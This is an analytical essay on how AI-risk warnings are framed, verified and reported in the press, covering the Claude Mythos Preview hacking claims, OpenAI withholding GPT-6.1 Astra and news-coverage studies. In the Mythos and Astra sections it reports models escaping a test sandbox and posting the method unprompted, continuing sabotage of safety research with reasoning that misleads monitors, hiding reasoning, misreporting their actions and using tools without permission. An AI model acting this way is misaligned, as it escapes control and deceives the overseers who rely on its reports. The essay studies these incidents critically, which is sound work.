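If signatories' opinions have a correlation of just 0.1, 1,134 signatures provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and so do 50,000. The 0.1 is illustrative, but with any fixed correlation above zero, extra signatures soon stop adding much. Some people also sign repeatedly, such as Max Tegmark, Gary Marcus, Tristan Harris and Connor Leahy, who signed both the pause letter and the statement against Anthropic.

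It is more useful to ask what each signer is in a position to know. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, knows directly how far AI can automate his company's research, but winning a Fields medal gives a mathematician no special insight into Anthropic's lobbying. In both cases the names are a good reason to look for the evidence, and a politician may reasonably count them as a sign of concern among experts. But readers can't tell from the names how likely the harm is or when it might come.

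### Protests and the language of alarm

Protesters also time demonstrations to events, though a demonstration can come long after the launch that prompted it. PauseAI protested over the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three months after that model's release. The protest on the day of Anthropic's listing addressed much broader concerns. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), more than 100 people gathered over issues ranging from a financial bubble to companies conducting their own research with models they could not control. Some demanded a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

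Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence statement of 2023, spoke there, as did Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from the company in September, accusing AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

Police arrested about four people. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported that they had blocked the building's front doors and that one was a co-founder of Stop AI, a more confrontational group. Both headlines were about the arrests, and neither mentioned the demand for a ban. Blocking the doors probably brought the protest more coverage but drew attention away from its message.

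Violence earlier in the year had drawn attention to how such groups speak. On 10 April 2026, a few days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Two days later they arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near the house, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

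Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attack. Fortune described PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions after the attack". The suspect had a manifesto that warned of human extinction. Nolan pointed out that hostility to AI had much broader causes, including jobs, energy use and lawsuits over deaths, and that AI companies had spent years describing their own products as dangerous.

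The manifesto links the suspect's fears to the argument about extinction, but it does not show where he picked them up. They may have come from campaigners or from the industry, since Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic's prospectus for investors later warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Campaigners who believe a company may cause a catastrophe cannot be expected to keep quiet because a violent person might agree with them, but they can decide what to ask of the people they alarm. *Pacing the Frontier* gave its readers a specific request to a government. The statement against Anthropic told readers to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but not how. Neither text encourages violence, but telling frightened readers what they can lawfully do is more useful to them than telling them whom to blame.

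They can also say what their alarm is based on, which matters even more if the predicted harm does not arrive. In November Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, the other non-profit that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive had signed four months earlier. He supported this serious accusation only with the opinions of colleagues he did not name.

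## Claude Mythos Preview, from announcement to outside review

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would restrict the model because of its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute published its own test results about six days later, and a broad review of the public evidence took two months. In the meantime, officials, safety organisations and security experts had to rely mostly on Anthropic's documents to decide how seriously to take the warning.

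### The first three days

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model along with a plan to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic claimed a leap in Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and write exploits (working attacks that use them). It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". The announcement described three, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

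For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once Anthropic releases the details of a flaw, anyone can use the hash to check that the company already had those details in April. At the time, readers had a few published examples, Anthropic's benchmark scores and a promise to report more within 90 days.

On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model. News reports, such as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI (2)* (2026), made the meeting public on 9 and 10 April. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of chief executives at five. The reporters' sources were anonymous, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell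 Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, so Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public did. But if they relied mainly on Anthropic's briefings, their alarm gave its warning no independent support. Readers cannot tell from news of an urgent meeting whether that was the case.

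Some commentators accepted the warning quickly. On launch day, Willison (2026) published a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic could find and exploit vulnerabilities "in all of the world's major software at scale". This claim went further than the published evidence, which included only a few working exploits.

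80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and produces a podcast about AI risk, recorded the explainer *How scary is Claude Mythos?* on 9 April. Its host, Wiblin (2026), worked through 303 pages of Anthropic's documents but had no outside test of the model's hacking to draw on. He opened by saying that Anthropic had built an AI that could "break into almost any computer on Earth". The written introduction called Mythos better at hacking "than any human alive", while Anthropic had said only that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans".

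Wiblin was much more critical of Anthropic's reassuring findings than of its hacking results. He gave three reasons to doubt the company's finding that Mythos was its best-aligned model so far, including a training error that may have taught the model to hide its reasoning. But he repeated the hacking results with few of their conditions.

For example, he reported that Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a serious attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the test had left out some of the browser's critical defences. Nearly all the full successes used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. The 72% result is therefore a poor guide to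 how often the model could attack an up-to-date browser.

### The UK institute's tests in April and May

The UK's AI Security Institute began by testing Mythos on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model hacks a system to retrieve a hidden flag. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

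These tasks test skills one at a time, so the institute also had models attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

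The simulation was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model "would be able to attack well-defended systems".

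This was good support for part of Anthropic's warning. But the institute had used targets built for testing, so the test could not confirm or refute Anthropic's most striking claim, which was about unknown flaws in software that people use every day.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos and for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The second simulation in the table, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. In April, Mythos had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary IT sections, so that failure was little evidence of the model's skill with industrial systems.

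| Model | Attempts that completed the corporate network attack | Attempts that completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version in the April report | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the first column alone does not prove that the newer version was better. The second column is stronger evidence, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

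The newer version mattered more because, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using it since 7 April, while the institute's first report had covered an earlier one. The most careful public evidence in April therefore probably understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had launched.

The institute also calculates time horizons for cybersecurity, meaning the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In February it had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

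### Two readings for policymakers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote its memo, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, after the April test, so it could use both the test and Anthropic's documents. The memo told policymakers to treat Mythos, and the wider trend in AI hacking, as a national security risk that needed "urgent action". It also said that most evaluations of such models, including Mythos, relied mainly on what developers reported. It therefore recommended, among other things, that the US government build its own capacity to test these models.

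Much of the memo's argument would hold even if Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. IAPS's main concern was that AI would find flaws faster than people could fix them, and it had separate evidence that fixing was already slow. In a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed security updates at least once a month. Money for fixing open-source software would be useful however large or small an advance Mythos was.

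The memo's evidence on the speed of exploitation was weaker. It reported that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. If those figures group flaws by disclosure date, the latest ones are too low, because flaws disclosed in 2026 have not yet had two years to be exploited.

On 29 April, the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, published a different reading, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers were focusing too much on what criminals might do with the model. They were more worried about what it might do by itself when given a hard goal and weak restrictions. Most of their evidence came from the system card that Anthropic had published on launch day, three weeks earlier.

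One of their examples was an early version of Mythos that had escaped from a closed test environment. According to Wiblin, a simulated user had told the model to try to escape, so the escape showed capability. The better evidence of propensity is that the model then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili also relied on sabotage tests by the UK institute. Mythos did not start sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In other runs, the testers made it appear that the model had already begun, then checked whether it would continue. Wiblin reports that an earlier version continued 12% of the time and a later one 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos did continue, its written reasoning failed to match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for previous models.

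The mismatch is worrying because monitors read that reasoning to detect misconduct. But a test that starts halfway through the sabotage measures how reliably a model stops, and gives little evidence of how often it would begin. Verma and Tkeshelashvili had better support for their practical recommendation to release models in stages and watch them closely after each stage, because Anthropic had noticed its most concerning incidents only while monitoring the model's use inside the company.

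### The charge that the warning was marketing

Around the third week of April, Sam Altman went on the Core Memory podcast and accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million. The comparison was unfair about the money, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in usage credits, although participants would have to pay once the credits ran out.

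Altman also runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which had just announced that it would withhold a cybersecurity model of its own from the general public. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate. Neowin added that there was "still no independent way to verify" Anthropic's claims, though the UK institute had published its results more than a week earlier.

The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* quoted two other critics who took the danger seriously but objected to how Anthropic presented it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at the startup Corridor, acknowledged a real threat from AI hackers but mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick", in particular its cute cartoons about dangerous products. David Sacks, by then head of President Trump's council of technology advisers, said the world had to take the threat seriously but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics".

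The same article quoted Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, who expected "some sort of catastrophic attack" involving AI agents before the end of the year. Her company was one of Anthropic's partners and sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial interest too.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, first responded in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He thought the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic said but praised the company's "admirable restraint". He was harsher in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, where he wrote that "we were played". His reasons were that Anthropic had made the test easier by switching off a defence, that freely available models could already do much of the same work, and that Mythos was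 only incrementally better than its predecessors.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport made a similar argument from a single benchmark, on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called this "solid incremental progress". But Mythos failed about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6 (16.9% compared with 33.4%), so the same scores could support a more dramatic description.

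The most influential technical objection came from AISLE, a startup that sells AI tools for finding security flaws. Its researchers asked eight cheaper models to look for two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models found one flaw, but only one model fully identified the other. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone who tests a client's security by trying to break in), explains that the eight models had received the relevant code and hints about what to look for. Mythos had received a whole program and a general request to find a flaw.

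Semgrep, another security company, gave several models the right files without the hints, which was closer to Anthropic's conditions, and none identified either flaw. AISLE had not tested whether the cheaper models could build working exploits. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that Mythos might still have an advantage at building exploits, so its headline is too strong.

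AISLE's Stanislav Fort replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay that people were confusing these small experiments with the company's full system. He claimed the full system matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Even if he is right, a specialised system built by experts is different from a small model working alone. His claim would support the view that attackers did not need Mythos, but not that Mythos was unremarkable.

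The security researcher Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's work twice within days. In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, he said that many smaller models were just as capable. The penetration tester later noted that Schneier apparently advises AISLE. Schneier was more careful in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay he wrote with David Lie. They credited Anthropic with trying to act responsibly but said it had shown the public only a "highlight reel".

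Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it had not published a false-alarm rate for the model's unfiltered output. If a model reports thousands of imaginary flaws along with the real ones, many skilled people still have to sort them. This was the most useful criticism made in April, because Anthropic could answer it with data.

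A commenter on *Against credulous AI hype* answered the general accusation of hype by arguing that companies do not usually advertise by publishing long documents about their own mistakes, such as the training error Anthropic had disclosed. This is a fair defence of the system card as a whole, but a weaker one of the hacking claims, because an AI that can break the world's best-tested software must also be extremely good with code, and Anthropic sells that ability. The warning was good publicity whether or not it was true, so knowing Anthropic's motive would not establish how dangerous the model was.

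### Wiblin's answer to his critics

By May, people could compare the warnings with some results from real software. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had his code scanned with Mythos, which reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. He called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 25 in January, and credited Mythos with 271 of them.

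The two results are compatible. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, and it is a much smaller target than a browser, so there was less left to find.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to criticism that he had been too alarmist. He was "50/50" on the question in the title. He withdrew the line about almost any computer on Earth and said he regretted using it. iPhones, for example, are very hard to break into remotely, and Anthropic had not published enough to show that Mythos could fully take over every up-to-date Windows, Mac or Linux machine. Finding a serious flaw is also only part of a successful attack. He said he was new to producing such pieces quickly and had "some lessons to learn".

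He still defended the overall message that AI had become a huge issue for computer security. He cited the Firefox figures and the hashes, which would damage Anthropic's credibility if it could not produce the flaws behind them. He also pointed out that governments and banks were acting as if the claims were true, though he acknowledged some might just want to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Wiblin issued a specific, public correction, which is more than most commentators offered. He also argued that if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos, the case for concern would only be stronger, because the ability would be spreading faster. This is reasonable for someone deciding how much to spend on security, but less convincing as a defence of the original video. If both a large lead and no lead count as grounds for alarm, the argument cannot show that he was right about Mythos in particular.

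### Epoch AI's review in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a related model for general use, Claude Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he traced back to GPT-2 in 2019. The release was consistent with the April announcement, in which Anthropic had said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, with better safeguards. But it came only nine weeks later, which surprised anyone who had understood the restriction as long-term. The UK institute later lost access to Mythos because of a US directive against use by foreign nationals, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

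Two days after the release, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It separated finding flaws from exploiting them, which much of the April argument had not done.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but the gap is wide on some individual tests. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, Mythos achieved the most serious kind of exploit for 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 for one or two.

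Epoch also explained why some critics had seen no difference between the two models. The critics had read the numbers correctly, but several early comparisons had used the weaker version of Mythos, and others had used benchmarks so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 major organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given maintainers of important software up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. The number of flaws found depends on how hard people search and how good their tools are, and both had increased at once. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

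Epoch thought the model's practical advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. The penetration tester was more confident that Mythos was also much better at finding flaws, based partly on a private benchmark from XBOW, a security company with early access to the model. XBOW called Mythos "a major advance" at finding possible flaws when it could read the source code. Epoch's conclusion is safer because outsiders cannot inspect that benchmark.

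### Which April statements held up

Anthropic's claim of a leap in writing exploits held up well. Even at the low end of Epoch's interval, Mythos was three months ahead of trend. Marcus described the model as only incrementally better, and Schneier remarked that many smaller models were just as capable. Both were wrong about writing exploits but closer to the truth about finding flaws.

The claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities now has partial support. Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer and critic of Anthropic, broke down the figures from a later company update. Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6%, or nearly 1,600, were real. If the unchecked ones were equally reliable, the total would be about 5,600, which would justify "thousands". That estimate is too high if the reviewers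 started with the most convincing cases. Some of the real flaws may also be less serious than the model rated them.

The update also partly answered Schneier and Lie by showing that about one in eleven of the checked reports was a false alarm. Ottenheimer was more struck that only 75 of the 530 flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers had a fix. These figures fit IAPS's April warning that repairs would fall behind discovery.

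The broadest claims held up least well. Wiblin withdrew his, and nobody has published evidence for Mowshowitz's claim about all of the world's major software. The UK institute's April conclusion needed no correction because it described only what the institute had tested. When the institute retested, the model performed better, but the networks again had no defenders, so the question about well-defended systems remained open.

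Anthropic and IAPS had predicted that these abilities would soon spread. IAPS estimated that US adversaries could have models as capable as Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and as capable as Mythos by November. The AI Security Institute later tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. Counting from those two models' release dates, this level of skill was freely available by about June, so IAPS's September estimate was too late for the narrow tasks.

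## How journalists report a warning and what it does to readers

Most people learn of a warning about a frontier model from a news story, often written by someone who has read only another news story. Each retelling is more likely to lose the warning's conditions than its conclusion, as happened with Palisade's shutdown tests and some early claims about Mythos. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good case to trace because the news spread from one newspaper to the rest of the press overnight.

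### Briefings and exclusives

An organisation can show reporters its material early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. This gives reporters time to read a long document and find someone who disagrees with it, while the organisation controls when the stories appear and often who attends the briefing. If the embargo also stops reporters from showing the material to outsiders, the first stories will contain little independent comment.

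In an exclusive, one outlet gets the news before the others. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, and noted that OpenAI had told Axios first. An exclusive gives the reporter access to people who know the facts. But when a company offers it, the company chooses the outlet and the day, and its account is the only one until other outlets report the story.

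The wording of a warning can become stronger in the following weeks. On 24 August, Prairie Public (2026) carried an interview in which an NPR reporter said that, according to OpenAI, the same model "had the potential to carry out damaging cyberattacks" without human involvement. This wording attributed a capability to the model, whereas OpenAI's earlier phrase had described a gap in the company's knowledge. The stronger wording turned out to be justified in this case, since OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity when it launched the model in September.

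The Wall Street Journal broke the story about GPT-6.1 Astra at 6 pm New York time on 28 September. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing of the model, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

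### One night of headlines

Other outlets published their own versions within about four hours, and they disagreed about what had happened to the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* was vaguer. The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the release (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and that version spread to other sites through NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) matched the Journal's account.

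The choice of verb matters because a delayed model is still due for release. Zeff had reported that OpenAI would focus on making future models safer instead. The next Astra model OpenAI launched was GPT-6.2, seven weeks later, so "scraps" and "cancels" were more accurate.

Smaller changes in wording also altered the reported findings. Zeff wrote that the model showed "higher levels of deception" than its predecessor, while Ray wrote of "high levels of deception" without the comparison. These are different claims, because a rate can double and still be low.

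By the next morning the wording was harsher. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described a model that hid some of its actions and exceeded its instructions, but gave no example of cheating. It also reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, whereas Jain had talked about users. "Lied" implies intention, which testers cannot establish just by comparing what a model said it did with what it actually did.

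Some versions also made the original source harder to find. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) supported its central claim with a link to a Reddit thread about the Journal's report. Hallelujah 95.5's *OpenAI Halts New AI Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), a radio station's story tagged "ai-assisted", said in its summary that the decision "follows incidents of rogue AI behavior". Zeff had also mentioned such incidents, but made clear that they had occurred across the industry. Readers of the shorter version could easily think that GPT-6.1 Astra had caused them.

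A later writer can also restore missing conditions. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), an Indian news agency's story, drew on the Journal and The Washington Post. It explained why users need an accurate account of what an agent has done, and noted that neither newspaper had given a new release date. It also mentioned that OpenAI's agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways, but described this as a separate development.

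### What the Science Media Centre asked

The Science Media Centre is a British press office that supplies journalists with comments from scientists. On 29 September it published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a page of quotations that reporters could use without calling anyone. In August, the NPR reporter called one computer scientist, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, who approved of OpenAI's pause. The page offers longer comments from more people, but many newsrooms may end up quoting the same few.

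The page includes the questions that Fazl Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered:

- Did he welcome OpenAI's move?
- What did the concerns about "staying in scope and authorisation" mean?
- Did the flaws pose "a genuine safety risk to the wider public"?
- Should companies and governments consider slowing down, "or is there too much dystopian narrative?"

None of these questions is about how likely harm was or what evidence OpenAI had published. The last one also presents two views as alternatives, even though someone can find the coverage too gloomy and still want development to slow down.

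Barez, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, welcomed the decision. Barez and Newman-Griffis also thought such decisions should not be left to companies. Barez asked for independent oversight, and Newman-Griffis asked for government-led regulation.

Barez, Newman-Griffis and Baronchelli disagreed about slowing down. Barez saw "real momentum" for it among the leading developers. Newman-Griffis said it "isn't the point" and that talk of it had brought little change. Baronchelli wanted to slow the deployment of models with unresolved risks but continue the research needed to understand them.

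The experts were also working from limited information. Barez pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms, so he explained what he thought they meant. He said the flaws could pose a serious risk to the public, especially if the model had access to people's real data and accounts.

Baronchelli addressed the missing question without being asked. He called the failure of agents to respect boundaries a real public safety risk, but added that nothing OpenAI had made public showed "how likely this particular model was to cause harm". That caveat is the most useful statement on the page for anyone judging the warning, but it comes in the second half of a longer sentence, so a reporter short of space could easily end the quotation at the comma and leave it out.

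He also gave reporters a more memorable line, comparing OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision, because the company knew about the failures. But readers cannot learn from the comparison how often the failures happened.

### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November, Axios published a much more alarming report about models that the public could not use. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Mills also reported that some models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced showed signs of hiding their reasoning.

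The headline, "models too powerful to ever release", was stronger than the article, in which Mills reported that some insiders thought the problem was fixable. In the most striking quotation, an unnamed researcher discussed what would happen if companies made models that were "actually smarter than us". Mills wrote that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so the researcher was describing future systems.

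Readers can check some of the article, because Mills quoted public posts by Sam Altman and by Anthropic's alignment lead. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. These replies show that the companies took the issue seriously, but they do not confirm what the unnamed sources said about the tests.

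| What a reader wants to know | Science Media Centre round-up | Axios report |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | Names and employers | Mostly unnamed people |
| Could they have seen the model or its test results? | They discuss public information | Some apparently had, but readers cannot tell which |
| What exactly did they say? | Written answers | A few quotations, mostly paraphrase |
| How many people agree? | Each expert answers individually | "Many employees", with no count |
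| How likely is harm? | Baronchelli says the public information does not show this | No figure |

Anonymity is reasonable here, since employees who discuss unreleased models could lose their jobs, but readers can't tell how common the fear is. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 staff between them in July, according to the LinkedIn figures used to analyse *Pacing the Frontier*. Even if all 25 sources worked there, they would be only about 1 in 640 of the staff, though they may still have described their colleagues' views accurately.

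The same day, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) changed Mills's "more than two dozen sources" to "dozens of employees". But Mills had spoken to people both inside and outside the companies, and had not described anyone as panicking.

### Which AI risks the news covers

Researchers have also measured how the press covers AI risk in general. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) downloaded 31,252 English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported a negative effect of AI. It found 12,385, about 40% of the total, and sorted them into seven kinds of risk. On a sample hand-labelled by the researchers, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

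The two dominant kinds of risk were malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, and economic, social and environmental harm. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each risk, and one article could mention several.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
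| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, received less attention. Their share was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%).

US coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 36.2%. Right-leaning outlets worried that governments would use AI to promote left-wing views, while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right content. On system failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. Only about 460 articles came from right-leaning outlets,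 so their percentages are less certain than those for the whole country.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a broader study by the same researchers, covers 27 countries. It analyses 16,312 articles that reported negative effects, using a different set of categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
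| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, including weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of the AI articles the researchers downloaded. It was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share (9.0%), and Africa had the lowest. Extinction warnings were a small part of the coverage over these three years, although they can dominate a day's headlines, as the 2023 statement did.

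The figures from this second study are less reliable. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 against the human labels, and put 14.6% of the test items in a clearly wrong category. The researchers therefore kept only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant items. They dropped the category for system failures, so the 27-country study cannot show how much attention the press paid to such failures.

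Neither study treats near-term risk from frontier models as a separate category. The six-country study, for example, counts cyberattacks together with election disinformation. Both samples end in October 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026, and omit many paywalled articles. The studies also overlap in period, method and countries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

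### Whether the wording changes readers' minds

Critics of AI coverage often object to language that treats models like people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects readers. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a paid survey site, between January and May 2026, and kept 815 who had passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI.

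Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got wording that described the systems as human-like, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half got the same content in plainer terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues then compared how much each group's views had changed on 13 measures, including job losses, loss of control and the value of safety testing.

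They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare two explanations of the same data:

BF = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is no effect)

A factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely if there is an effect than if there is none. When the data for both technologies were combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave evidence that human-like wording had no effect, and the other was inconclusive. There could still be a small effect, or one that builds up over months of reading.

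A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change.

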